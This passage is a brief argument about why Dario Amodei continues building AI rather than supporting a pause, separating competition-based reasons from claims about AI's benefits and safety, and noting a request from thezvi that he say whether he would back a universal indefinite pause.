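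Even a sound estimate of what would happen if she stopped helps an executive only if competition is her reason for continuing. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. Only the first concerns competition. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. An executive who would continue even if all her rivals stopped is not continuing because of competition, so she has to defend her decision on the benefits and safety of AI.
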